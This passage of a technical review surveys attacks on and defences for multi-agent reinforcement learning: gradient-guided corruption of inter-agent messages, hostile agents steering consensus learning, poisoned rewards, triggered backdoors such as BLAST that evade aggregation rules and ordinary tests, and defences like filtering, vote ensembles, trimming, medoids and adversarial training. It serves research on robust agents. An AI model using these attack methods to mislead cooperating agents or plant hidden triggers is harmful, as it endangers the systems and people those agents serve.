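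Their grid also favoured the attacker. They made the solar plants very large so that the effect would show within a short simulation, and the voltage already tended to run high. The model has no inertia and no rules on how quickly a plant may change the voltage. They write that under such rules, the operator would disconnect the attacker after the first oscillation.

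## False messages between agents during operation

The compromised agents described so far did harm through their physical actions. When agents communicate, an attacker can also mislead them by changing their messages, even if every sensor reads correctly and the agent whose messages are false behaves normally.

### How agents learn a code

In a learned communication system, each agent encodes what it observes as a message, usually a short list of numbers. The receiving agent's network takes in the messages along with its own observation, and its action depends on both:

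$$m_t^j=f^j(o_t^j),\qquad a_t^i\sim\pi^i(\cdot\mid o_t^i,\,m_t^{-i}).$$

Here $f^j$ is the encoder of agent $j$, and $m_t^{-i}$ is the set of all messages that reach agent $i$. The agents learn what the numbers in a message mean during training. In some methods, the training signal flows back from the receiver's network through the message into the sender's encoder, which adjusts to produce messages that help the receiver act well. Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) instead treats sending a message as a second kind of action. The agent picks a message from a fixed list and learns by trial and error which choices lead to higher reward.

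Agents need extra training to learn a code for communicating with each other. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) found this with agents that defend a computer network, though the communicating agents beat QMIX when ordinary user traffic masked the threats.

### Why a message is not just another sensor reading

An operator can check a suspicious voltage against neighbouring voltages and the power line's equations. A learned message such as (0.83, −0.21) has no units and obeys no physical law, so the receiver can check little more than whether each number is in the permitted range. Not all messages are this hard to check, because some agents exchange meaningful quantities, such as the speed limits on Interstate 24. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) proposes replacing learned numerical messages with symbolic ones that people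 can read.

A single false broadcast also becomes an input to every teammate's policy at the same step, whereas a false sensor reading affects only the policies that use that sensor.

*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an attacker reaches only some of the messages but can change those without limit.

Messages can also carry partly processed sensor data. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021), drones and self-driving vehicles shared the internal representations their networks computed from cameras or laser scanners, and a malicious agent sabotaged a victim by sending it altered representations.

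### Choosing which messages to corrupt

Earlier attacks on messages mostly picked their targets arbitrarily. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, asked how much more damage an attacker could do by choosing which agent to attack, which messages to change and at which time steps. Their attacker knows the victims' networks completely and intercepts messages to one agent at a time. It can change each message by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.

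The attacker first needs a loss function to say what counts as a good attack. Let $Q(a)$ be the victim's estimate of future reward for action $a$, $p(a)$ the probability obtained by applying a softmax to these estimates, and $D(a)=\max_b Q(b)-Q(a)$ the loss of value from taking $a$ instead of the best action. The attacker tries to increase one of the following:

$$L_u=-\log p(a_{\text{best}}),\qquad L_m=\log p(a_{\text{worst}}),\qquad L_w=\frac{\sum_a D(a)\log p(a)}{\sum_a D(a)}.$$

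The older, untargeted loss $L_u$ only pushes the victim away from the action it values most. Suppose a robot values left at 5.0, right at 4.9 and waiting at 1.0. An untargeted attack may succeed by making it go right, which does almost no harm. The maximum loss $L_m$ targets waiting, which does more harm but may be harder to induce. The weighted loss $L_w$ is a compromise that weights each action by the harm it would do, here about 2% for right and 98% for waiting.

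The same loss then guides the other choices. For each message, the method adds up the absolute gradients of the loss with respect to the message's entries:

$$P(i,j)=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{j\to i,k}}\right|.$$

A large $P(i,j)$ means a small change to the message from $j$ would have a large effect on agent $i$. For each agent, the attacker adds up the $P(i,j)$ values of the highest-ranked messages. It picks the agent with the largest total as the victim and attacks only when that total passes a threshold. The attacker then uses projected gradient descent to generate the false messages.

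Standen and colleagues tested this on two ways of communicating. In observation sharing, agents send what they observe. In RIAL, they choose among four code words, each a pair of numbers such as (1, −1). The five environments were a navigation game, two versions of a hunt in which three predators catch six prey, and two road networks with up to 5 and up to 20 cars. Each combination of communication method and environment was tested with attacks on roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, for a total of 30 scenarios. The comparison attacks used six older timing rules, random choice of messages and the untargeted loss.

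The largest effects came from the 20-car network with observation sharing. Without an attack, the cars had 0.14 collisions per episode. Under attack they had:

| Steps attacked | Weighted loss | Maximum loss | Older rule: strategic timing | Older rule: max-min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.55 | 11.94 | 8.08 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 17.29 | 18.03 | 15.23 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 15.29 | 14.06 | 22.00 | 0.17 |

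The max-min ratio attack changed the victim's action at every step it attacked but caused almost no collisions, presumably because it attacked when stopping and going were about equally safe. A high rate of changed actions is therefore poor evidence that an attack is dangerous.

These cars can only stop or go, so there is just one wrong action and all three losses push towards it. With two actions, $L_w$ and $L_m$ are identical, so the gap between their columns must come from chance or details of the implementation. Yet using the untargeted loss $L_u$ in the new method nearly eliminated the damage. This is probably because the gradient of $L_u$ is tiny when a car's policy strongly favours one action and grows as that preference weakens, which directs the attack to moments when a wrong action does no harm.

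### The half where the new methods did not help

Standen and colleagues report that the combined method had the greatest impact in half of the 30 scenarios, where the average improvement was 42%. Ranking the messages did at least as well as choosing them at random in 29 of the 30.

In the other half, an older rule sometimes did best, as it did at the highest attack rate in the table. Elsewhere, hardly anything worked. In one of the two hunts with RIAL, only one older rule significantly affected reward, and only at the highest attack rate.

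Some attacks helped the team. In the navigation game, attacking a quarter of the steps with the maximum loss raised the average reward from 1.56 to 1.98 with observation sharing and from 0.68 to 1.20 with RIAL. This should be impossible if the victims already choose their best actions. The new losses rely on the victims' estimates of which actions are bad, and here those estimates were evidently wrong. So the method is most reliable against competent agents, and an attack's failure may be due more to the victim's poor training than to its robustness.

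Poor training doesn't explain all of the results, though. On the 20-car network without attacks, the RIAL team earned slightly more reward than the observation-sharing team (−25.8 against −28.2), and attacks with the new losses barely affected the RIAL team. Perhaps the RIAL cars hardly needed their messages, or perhaps the discrete code protected them, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

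Standen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a simple defence that a discrete code allows, which is to replace every incoming message with the nearest valid one. The code words (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 2 apart, so rounding would undo any change smaller than 1, which covers nearly the whole budget in these experiments. An attacker would then have to replace one code word with another, which rounding can't detect.

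### Filtering and rebuilding messages

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021) tried to repair false messages before they reached the other agents. Their attacker controls one agent's messages but does not change its physical behaviour. It uses PPO to learn which false messages reduce the team's reward, with a penalty that keeps them close to the genuine ones.

The filter consists of two networks used in sequence. The detector estimates the probability that each message needs repair. The reconstructor turns each flagged message into an estimate of the original, and the receivers get the repaired messages along with the unflagged ones. Both networks train in simulation, where the true labels and original messages are available. The reconstructor also trains on genuine messages, which it learns to leave unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

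In a hunt with three predators, the attack cut the team's return by 40% in one version and 33% in another, and the filter restored it to near normal. On a simple road junction, the attack lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and it recovered to 96.4% with the filter. Disabling either stage of the filter made the defence ineffective.

Xue and colleagues next froze the filter and let the attacker train against it. Returns in the two hunts fell again, by around 30% and 20%. They then trained a whole population of attackers and filters, with each new one learning to beat the best mixture on the other side. Against such attackers, the resulting filters earned about 2% and 11% more in the two hunts than a filter trained the ordinary way. The improvement is small, and it isn't guaranteed against an attacker outside the population.

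Reconstruction also has a more basic limit. Yu and colleagues point out that a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know. Some of that information survives if an attacker only shifts the message, but the reconstructor has nothing to recover it from if the attacker replaces the message entirely.

Yu and colleagues therefore reduce the influence of doubtful messages instead of repairing them. Their method, ADMAC, scores each action based on the agent's own observations, then adds a contribution from each message. Each contribution is multiplied by the message's reliability, a number between 0 and 1 that a separate network estimates from the message and what the agent has seen. For example, a robot that has searched a spot and found nothing can discount a message that the target is there.

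In three simulated tasks with five agents each, ADMAC had the best overall performance under four kinds of attack. None of these attacks planned ahead, so the result is little evidence of how ADMAC would perform against an attacker that learns to beat the reliability estimate. The method is also weaker when messages contain unique information, because the agent has nothing to compare them with.

### Counting votes from subsets of messages

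*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), a method that, unlike filters, does not depend on recognising false messages. During training, an agent sees only $k$ randomly chosen messages at each step. In operation, it runs the same policy on every subset of $k$ messages and takes the majority vote of the resulting actions if they are discrete, or the median if they are continuous.

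The guarantee, or certificate, comes from counting. Suppose an agent receives five messages, one of them false, and $k=2$. There are 10 possible pairs, of which 4 contain the false message and 6 don't. If the action is a speed, the attacker can push four of the ten proposals as high as it likes, but the median still lies among the other six. If the clean pairs suggest between 40 and 50 miles per hour, the agent drives at between 40 and 50. In general, with $n$ messages received and $C$ of them corrupted, clean subsets must form a majority:

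$$\binom{n-C}{k}>\frac12\binom{n}{k}.$$

For five messages this gives:

| Corrupted messages | Subset size $k$ | Clean subsets | Median protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 6 of 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 4 of 10 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 3 of 10 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 2 of 5 | No |

Smaller subsets of messages tolerate more false messages but give each decision less information. If half or more of the messages are corrupted, no subset size works.

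Discrete actions need an extra condition. With one false message and $k=2$, the attacker can influence four votes, so the winning action needs at least five to ensure that at least one clean pair voted for it. If the six clean votes split evenly between left and right, the attacker's four votes can make the agent stop. The certificate therefore requires the genuine messages to agree to some extent, which the agent can check at each step by counting the votes.

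Even when the certificate holds, it guarantees only that the agent acts consistently with some clean subset of messages, which may lack an important one. For discrete actions, the guaranteed reward is the lowest the policy could get from any series of clean subsets, which may be much lower than its average. Sun and colleagues tested teams of nine and ten agents with $k=2$, where the counting condition covers two corrupted messages. With one or two corrupted messages, the victim's reward was similar to its reward without an attack. With three, AME still beat the undefended policy, although the guarantee no longer applied. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that didn't communicate, so any message defence should have to do better than switching communication off.

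Even without an attack, AME can lose useful information that only one sender holds, because the agent treats a lone truthful message the same way as a lone false one. If only one of five teammates has seen an obstacle, its message appears in 4 of the 10 pairs, and the other 6 can outvote those 4. Yu and colleagues found that AME performed badly without an attack for this reason. Their teams had five agents, so each agent received four messages, and the counting rule would require $k=1$ to protect against even one false message.

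In a sparse network where an agent receives only one or two messages, AME's condition allows none of them to be corrupted, so a gantry on Interstate 24 that receives messages from only one neighbour would get no protection. AME also protects only decisions made in operation, not the parameters that agents may exchange during training. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to a policy's inputs, provides a different kind of certificate.

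### What authentication solves

With authentication, each message carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The receiver can check who sent the message and whether anyone changed it on the way. This would block the interception that Standen and colleagues assume, unless the attacker also had the keys.

Signing messages wouldn't block the attack by Xue and colleagues, because the compromised agent would sign its own false message with a valid key. Sun and colleagues note that encryption has the same weakness, because an attacker who hacks a device can alter its messages before they are sent. An honest agent with a falsified sensor will also attach valid signatures to false messages.

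The ensemble method still requires authentication. The counting argument depends on a limit on the number of corrupted senders, and without authentication one hacked device could pose as three of the five senders and win every vote.

### Lost and delayed messages

An attacker who can't forge messages may still be able to block them, for example by jamming a radio link. Blocking requires no knowledge of the agents' code, and it can remove information that agents rely on when their own sensors fail. In *HALight* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, traffic-light controllers use messages from neighbouring intersections to make up for missing lane measurements.

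*CALF* (2026) summarises control engineers' standard remedies for unreliable networks. Actuators keep applying the last command when a packet is lost, and time stamps and sequence numbers reveal stale or out-of-order packets. These markers, combined with authentication, also help prevent an attacker from replaying an old but genuine message. For learned systems, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes methods that drop messages at random during training, store earlier messages to fill gaps, or learn how long to wait for late ones. For autonomous vehicles, *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines training under delay with a safety layer that guards against collisions.

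Some teams cope well with lost messages even without such training. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), four robots reliably reached their goals without collisions when communication was off for 75% of an episode. Each robot plans a short sequence of actions and keeps revising it. At 95%, only one robot finished in the example shown. These tests represent ordinary communication failures. A jammer could do more damage with far less than 75% loss by blocking messages only when two robots are about to meet.

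## Attacks on the learning process and aggregation rules that resist them

False messages sent during training can change what the agents learn, and their policies then keep doing harm after the attacker has gone, whereas false messages to a trained team do harm only while the attacker keeps sending them. The danger is greatest when the agents learn from each other over a network instead of being trained by a central computer.

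### Learning by averaging with neighbours

Suppose five companies each run part of a power network. They want policies that are good for all five on average, but none wants to reveal its costs. Each company's agent sees the state of the network and everyone's actions, but only its own reward, so it can't tell whether an action helped the team.

Consensus-based learning solves this by having agents share what they have learned instead of their rewards. In an algorithm that Kaiqing Zhang and others published in 2018, each agent $i$ keeps its own critic $V(s;v^i)$ with parameters $v^i$. At every step it adjusts these parameters to its own reward, then replaces them with a weighted average over its neighbours and itself:

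$$\tilde v_t^i=v_t^i+\alpha_t\,\delta_t^i\,\nabla_v V(s_t;v_t^i),\qquad v_{t+1}^i=\sum_j c_t(i,j)\,\tilde v_t^j.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the step size, and the weights $c_t(i,j)$ add up to one. The prediction error $\delta_t^i$ is the agent's latest reward plus its discounted estimate for the next state, minus its estimate for the current state. The agent updates a second set of parameters, $\lambda^i$, in the same way to estimate the team's average reward. It uses both estimates to improve its policy, which it doesn't share.

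If three agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 6 in some situation, each would learn a different value alone. Averaging their estimates with balanced weights brings all three to the team average of 3, without any agent disclosing its reward.

### One agent that skips the averaging

In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) studied what happens when one agent learns from its own reward and sends its estimates to its neighbours but ignores theirs.

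Suppose two honest agents hold the value 9, the stubborn agent holds 0, and the honest agents repeatedly average all three values equally. Their values fall to 6, then 4, then 2.67, and keep approaching 0 because the stubborn agent never changes its value. The honest agents' own rewards pull them back towards 9, but this pull fades because the algorithm shrinks the step size over time while the averaging weights stay large. Even with a fixed step size of 0.01, they would settle at about 0.18.

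Figura and colleagues prove the general result for critics that are weighted sums of fixed features. Every agent's critic and reward estimate converge with probability one to the values that fit only the hostile agent's rewards. All policies then converge to a local optimum of the hostile agent's objective. The proof covers one hostile agent that sends the same values to every neighbour.

The agents also end up in complete agreement, so an operator who monitored only whether they agreed would see a healthy learning process.

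In the experiment, five agents moved on a six-by-six grid. Each had a target cell and lost reward for its distance from it and for collisions. All five could communicate, and they used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. After 200 training episodes without an attacker, every agent reached its target, but with one attacker, only the attacker did. The attacker's reward depended on its own position and collisions, so the honest agents had learned a team objective that didn't include their own targets.

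### Discarding the extremes

The obvious defence is to replace the mean with a rule that one bad value can't move far, such as a trimmed mean. To allow for up to $H$ attackers, an agent drops the $H$ highest and $H$ lowest values it receives and averages the rest. Suppose it receives 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.05 and 50. The mean is 10.81, but with $H = 1$ the agent drops 0.9 and 50 and gets 1.05.

After trimming, any surviving false value lies within the range of the honest ones. If a false value above every honest value survived, the $H$ values dropped from the top would be at least as high, so they would also be false. There would then be $H+1$ attackers, more than the $H$ allowed for.

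But an attacker can still bias the result by sending a value inside that range. The four honest values average 1.0125. If the attacker sends 1.1 instead of 50, the trimmed mean is still 1.05, and the attacker's value is identical to an honest neighbour's. Sending 0.9 lowers the trimmed mean to about 0.983. These errors are small, but the attacker can repeat them at every training step. They also grow with the spread of the honest values, which is wide when agents have very different rewards.

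A critic has many parameters, and the usual method trims extreme values of each one separately. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows in a simulation that an attacker can still distort the team's estimates. Three honest agents estimated a team reward with two parameters while an attacker kept sending the same false pair of values. Despite the trimming, the team's estimate for one state rose above the reward that any honest agent received there.

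For example, three honest agents send the parameter pairs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the critic's prediction for the current state is the sum of the pair. The attacker sends (3, 3), with each entry inside the honest range. Dropping the smallest and largest value of each parameter and averaging the rest gives 2.5 for both. The combined prediction is therefore 5, although all three honest agents predict 4.

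### How many neighbours an agent needs

Trimming also discards honest values, so it can stop honest agents from reaching agreement. For example, if one group of agents holds the value 0 and another holds 1, agents in the first group may discard every value they receive from the second as too high, and the two groups then never agree.

A condition called r-robustness prevents this. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside its group. Against $H$ attackers, the network must be $(2H+1)$-robust. Of the $2H+1$ outside neighbours, up to $H$ may be attackers, and trimming may remove another $H$, which still leaves one honest outside value.

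The condition implies minimum sizes. If one group is a single agent and the other is everyone else, the single agent must itself have $2H+1$ neighbours, because nobody else has more than one neighbour outside their group. And a network of $n$ agents in which everyone is linked to everyone is only $n/2$-robust, rounded up, so the team needs at least $4H+1$ members:

| Attackers | Minimum neighbours per agent | Minimum team size |
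|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 |

The four-generator microgrid was therefore too small for such filtering, even with extra links. The speed signs on Interstate 24 form a line, so each has at most two immediate neighbours, and a learning scheme that used only those links couldn't tolerate a single attacker.

Giving every robot many neighbours isn't sufficient either. Suppose two depots have ten robots each, and every robot is linked to the other nine in its depot and to one in the other depot. Each robot has ten neighbours, but only one is outside its depot, so the network isn't even 2-robust. Trimming against one attacker could then keep the two depots from reaching agreement.

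Checking the condition is also hard because the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently for every large network. An engineer can design a small network to meet the condition but may be unable to confirm that an existing large one does.

### Projecting onto the current prediction

In their second paper, Figura and colleagues reduce each neighbour's parameters to one number before trimming. All agents use the same features $\phi_t$ to describe the current state, so an honest agent's local update can only move its parameters along the direction $\phi_t$. Agent $i$ can therefore estimate the prediction error of neighbour $j$ from the parameters it receives:

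$$\epsilon_t^{ij}=\frac{\phi_t^{\top}\left(\tilde v_t^{j}-v_t^{i}\right)}{\alpha_t\lVert\phi_t\rVert^2}.$$

The estimate is exact once the two agents hold the same parameters. Agent $i$ then discards up to $H$ estimates above its own and up to $H$ below, averages the rest, and updates its critic with the result.

In the example with the pairs, this means that an honest agent compares the predictions 4, 4, 4 and 6, discards the 6 and keeps its prediction of 4. The attacker can still send any pair, but only the pair's sum affects the comparison.

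Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum if the network is $(2H+1)$-robust and the hostile agents' policies eventually stop changing. The size of the neighbourhood depends partly on how much the honest agents' rewards differ. If their rewards are identical, the neighbourhood of the critic's solution shrinks to a single point, and false parameters can't spoil what the critics learn.

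The experiments again used five agents on a grid, now for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps. One attacker was greedy, as in the first paper. Another was faulty and sent constant values. The strategic attacker, the most dangerous, knew the whole problem and trained its critic on the honest agents' rewards with the sign reversed. Without trimming, it drove the honest agents to minimise their own returns. With trimming at $H=1$, the honest agents learned near-optimal policies against all three attackers.

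These tests compare the new method with and without trimming, but they don't compare it with ordinary trimming of each parameter. Only the two-parameter simulation provides evidence that projection itself helps. The neural network version also applies projection only to the last layer and trims each parameter separately in the others, so those other layers still have the gap shown in the example.

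### Choosing the most central neighbour

Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, keep each parameter vector whole. The medoid of a set of vectors is the member with the smallest total distance to all the others:

$$\operatorname{Med}(X)=\arg\min_{y\in X}\sum_{x\in X}\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

For the four pairs in the earlier example, the total distance is 4.24 for (2, 2), 5.41 for the attacker's (3, 3), and 6.24 for each of the other two. The medoid is therefore (2, 2), which gives the correct prediction of 4. Because the medoid is always a vector that one of the agents sent, it can't combine entries from different agents.

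The soft-medoid is a weighted average that favors central vectors. Each vector's weight is proportional to $\exp(-D/T)$, where $D$ is its total distance to the others and $T$ is the temperature. Near $T=0$ the average is close to the medoid, and at very high $T$ it is close to the ordinary mean, which an attacker can move at will.

Bhowmick and colleagues show that the result stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the vectors are false. This guarantee is weak, since a bounded vector can still be a bad one. Their proofs that learning converges assume there is no attacker.

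An attacker can exploit ordinary averaging. If two honest agents send 1 and the attacker wants the average of the three to be 4, it sends 10. It can use this method to steer the target's parameters towards those of a harmful policy it has trained separately. With a median, the attacker must keep its own value in the middle, which limits how far it can push the result in one step.

In the simulations, eight agents learned the same task, such as controlling the HalfCheetah robot. The attacker altered the parameters that one agent sent to another. The soft-medoid gave the group the highest average reward under both attacks shown. But Bhowmick and colleagues designed those attacks against the mean and the median, and didn't test one designed against the soft-medoid.

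Four of the eight agents also had only one neighbour. With only two vectors to combine, each is equally far from the other, so the soft-medoid is just their average and offers no protection. The good results must therefore come from the other four agents. Finally, each agent ran its own copy of the environment, so no agent's actions affected the others, unlike in a power grid or on a road.

The three approaches compare as follows:

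| Rule | Main assumptions | Guarantee under attack | Cost per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming each parameter | At most $H$ attackers, $(2H+1)$-robust network | Each parameter stays within the honest range | A sort for every parameter |
| Projection, then trimming | The same, plus shared linear features and hostile policies that settle | Policies end up near a local optimum | A projection for every neighbour and one sort |
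| Medoid or soft-medoid | More than half of the vectors in each neighbourhood are honest | Parameters stay bounded | A distance for every pair of vectors |

### What "fully resilient" means

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) aims for the exact result the team would have learned without an attack. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to agents with critics and policies. "Fully" in both titles refers to this exactness, not to the range of attacks covered.

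Lee and Panagou consider a narrower range of attacks, in which all agents are honest and the attacker can only change or block a limited number of messages between them. They make this restriction because exact learning is generally impossible when agents themselves may be Byzantine. A hostile agent can behave exactly like an honest agent with a different private reward, and the other agents cannot check that reward.

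Trimming has two sources of error. First, a false value inside the accepted range is not removed. Second, agents trim independently, so agent A may discard agent B's value while B keeps A's. Some honest rewards then count more than others, and the team no longer learns the true average.

In their solution, each agent sends its message to its neighbours, which pass it on to their own neighbours. An agent therefore receives copies of the same message by several routes and accepts the content only if enough of them match.

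Suppose the attacker can corrupt one transmission per step, and two agents are joined by three routes, counting the direct link and any route through a shared neighbour. When one agent sends a message along all three routes, at least two true copies arrive and at most one false copy. If the receiver requires two matching copies, it will always accept the true message and reject any false one.

If a pair of agents had exactly two routes between them and the attacker corrupted a copy in only one direction, one agent would reject its partner's message while the partner accepted, and the imbalance would return. The network condition, called $(r,r')$-redundancy, prevents this. It requires every pair of agents to have either at least $r$ routes or at most $r'$, and the pairs with at least $r$ must connect the whole team. For $F$ corrupted transmissions, the actor-critic method needs $r>2F$ and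 $r'=r-2F-1$, and agents accept a message when $r-F$ copies match.

The Q-learning method needs $(6F+1,0)$-redundancy, which means seven routes for $F=1$. The actor-critic method needs only three, but this is because its attacker is weaker for the same $F$. In the Q-learning paper, the attacker can corrupt $F$ links in both directions in each of two rounds, or up to $4F$ one-way transmissions. To withstand four corrupted one-way transmissions, the actor-critic method would need nine routes.

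Lee and Panagou build such networks by linking $r$ central agents to each other and to every other agent. With ten agents, this takes at least 24 of the 45 possible links for $r=3$, 35 for $r=5$ and 42 for $r=7$. The condition is easy to check, since the computing time grows only with the cube of the number of agents, but it is hard to meet in a sparse physical network. Relaying also multiplies the traffic. An agent with nine neighbours sends nine copies of its own message, then up to 81 relayed ones.

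### The theorems and the experiments

In Q-learning, agents learn a table of the expected future reward or cost of each action in each state. Lee and Panagou prove that, with probability one, every agent's table converges to the optimal one if the network condition always holds and the agents keep trying every action in every state.

In the actor-critic method, the critics and reward estimates provably converge to the same values as without an attack. The policies converge to a locally stable solution of the attack-free learning process, which may not be the best possible policy. The proof covers only linear critics, but it doesn't require the attacker's behaviour to stabilise.

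The Q-learning experiment had ten robots and six tasks, each requiring a pair of robots. Costs depended on the task and the pair. The attacker corrupted one link per round, inserting the value 10,000. The new method found the optimal pair for all six tasks. An earlier method based on trimming chose the wrong pair for four of them, even though the network met that method's condition.

A trimming rule easily removes a value of 10,000, so the earlier method probably fails for another reason. Only the robots in the chosen pair bear a cost, and all the others report zero. The honest value that carries information about the pair's cost is therefore itself an outlier, and trimming tends to remove it. The comparison gives good reason for caution about trimming when rewards differ widely between agents, but the case is unusually favourable to the new method. The comparison also counts wrong choices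 without measuring how much more they cost.

In the actor-critic experiment, ten agents using neural networks had to form a circle around a landmark while an attacker added an offset to the parameters sent over one or two links. With the new method, the team earned about the same reward as a team that wasn't attacked. Ordinary trimming and the projection method of Figura and colleagues both settled at lower rewards, even though the communication network met the projection method's robustness condition.

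Neither experiment includes message authentication, an important alternative. If every agent is honest and its keys are safe, authentication lets receivers recognise any altered message without comparing copies. The attacker could still block messages, and uneven losses could bias the average, but this is a smaller problem. Comparing copies is most useful when agents can't authenticate messages from their neighbours' neighbours, or when an attacker has obtained the keys for a few links.

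### Filtering does not control the hostile agent

These rules protect what honest agents learn from each other, but they do not stop a hostile agent from acting. A robot can still block a corridor after every other agent has discarded its parameters, and a hostile generator controller can still set the wrong voltage.

The objective in Figura and colleagues' resilient method reflects this. The honest agents maximise

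$$J^{+}(\pi^{+},\pi^{-})=\frac{1}{N^{+}}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N^{+}}J^i(\pi^{+},\pi^{-}),$$

where $\pi^{+}$ and $\pi^{-}$ are the policies of the honest and hostile agents, and $N^{+}$ is the number of honest agents. They look for the best response to the hostile agents' behaviour, which may be much worse than what the team could achieve without them. If a hostile robot parks in the only doorway, the best response may be to wait. Improving on that requires removing the robot, which is a matter of detection and recovery.

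The requirement that hostile policies eventually settle is also hard to justify, because a deliberate attacker could change tactics whenever the honest agents adapt. In the experiments, the method still worked against a strategic attacker that kept changing its policy, but this was only one attacker on a small grid.

### Poisoned rewards

An attacker can also corrupt an agent's reward without compromising the agent itself. Suppose an attacker tampers with the energy meter of one agent out of five, so that a useful action appears to use more energy than it does and its measured reward falls by 10 units. The agent runs its learning algorithm correctly, but on false data, and shares the result with the others. With ordinary averaging, the team's estimate of the action's reward falls by 2 units, and if the action's true advantage was less than that, all five agents learn to avoid it.

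Trimming treats this agent like an attacker and limits its influence, as long as the total number of poisoned and hostile agents stays within $H$. Comparing copies doesn't help, because every copy of the agent's message contains the same error. Lee and Panagou's guarantee covers message transmission and assumes that each agent's reward is correct.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that a policy shows only after a particular trigger. In a typical attack, the attacker inserts the trigger into a share of the training episodes and changes the rewards in those episodes to favour the harmful action. A larger share makes the behaviour easier to learn, but makes the tampering easier to notice and can weaken normal performance. Researchers therefore measure both how often the trigger works and how much performance changes without it.

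*BLAST* (2025) plants a backdoor in one member of a cooperative team. The trigger is a pattern in how opponents move over several steps, so an attacker could activate the backdoor by moving that way, without touching any sensor. The attack alters the compromised agent's reward during training so that it learns to mislead its teammates once it has seen the pattern. The attack had a high success rate and little effect on normal performance in StarCraft battles and a pursuit game, with teams trained by QMIX, MAPPO and VDN (a simpler relative of QMIX).

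*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes an attack that splits a backdoor among several malicious agents. Each one hides a part in the policy it shares, and an honest agent that learns from all of them acquires the complete backdoor. Splitting the backdoor makes it harder to detect than if one policy contained all of it.

Aggregation rules give little protection against a backdoor like the one in *BLAST*. In the actor-critic methods of Figura and colleagues and of Lee and Panagou, agents exchange critics and reward estimates but not policies, so no neighbour examines the policy that contains the backdoor. Bhowmick and colleagues' agents do exchange policies, but they select the medoid by distance between parameters, and a small distance doesn't guarantee that two policies act alike when the trigger appears. Ordinary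 performance tests will also miss the backdoor unless they include the trigger.

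## Training policies to withstand attack

The training process that poisoned rewards and backdoors exploit to weaken a policy can also be used to strengthen it. Adversarial training does this by exposing the policy to attacks, as with Chung and Zhang's voltage controller. Choosing these attacks is hard because a policy learns to resist only the attacks it is trained on.

### The training loop

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the agents' policies, $\theta'$ those of the attacker, and $J$ the team's expected return when the two meet. Robust training tries to solve a maximin problem:

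$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\theta'}\;J(\theta,\theta').$$

The inner minimum is the attack that does a given policy the most harm. The outer maximum is the policy whose return under its own worst attack is highest. Nobody can solve this exactly for neural networks, so researchers approximate it with a loop:

1. Freeze the policies and train an attacker to lower their return.
2. Freeze the attacker and update the policies to raise their return under attack.
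3. Repeat until neither side improves.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* proposed a jointly trained attacker of this kind that applies disturbance forces to a single simulated robot. Many later methods reduce the joint training, for example by training one attacker and never updating it.

### Weak attackers and cycling

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) took that shortcut in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* and measured the effect of training against a weak attacker. A single agent ran a simulated transmission grid with 36 substations and 59 lines by switching connections and adjusting generators. The attacker could disconnect a line once every 50 steps, or about four hours of simulated time. An agent that does nothing on an unattacked grid scores 0, and a perfect score is 100.

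| Attacker in training | Score, no attack | Score, random attack | Score, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | −72.1 | −76.5 |
| Random | 42.2 | −60.2 | −85.7 |
| Learned | 56.3 | −24.1 | −39.0 |

Training the agent against random disconnections improved its performance against them but worsened it against the learned attacker. Testing with random attacks alone would have shown only the improvement. The agent trained against the learned attacker did much better, keeping the grid running under that attacker for about 28 hours instead of 4. But it still scored well below zero, and Pan and colleagues don't describe training a new attacker against it.

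They kept the attacker fixed because earlier research had found that alternating training converges slowly and adds no robustness. One possible cause is cycling, which can also occur in self-play. Suppose a controller takes a weighted average of two voltage sensors, and an attacker can shift either sensor by 10 volts, but not both. If the controller relies entirely on the first sensor, the attacker shifts that one. The controller then learns to rely on the second, the attacker switches to it, and the error returns to 10 volts. Training against earlier attackers as well as the latest one, as in the populations of message filters that Xue and colleagues trained, would push the controller toward equal weights, which limit the error to 5 volts whatever the attacker does.

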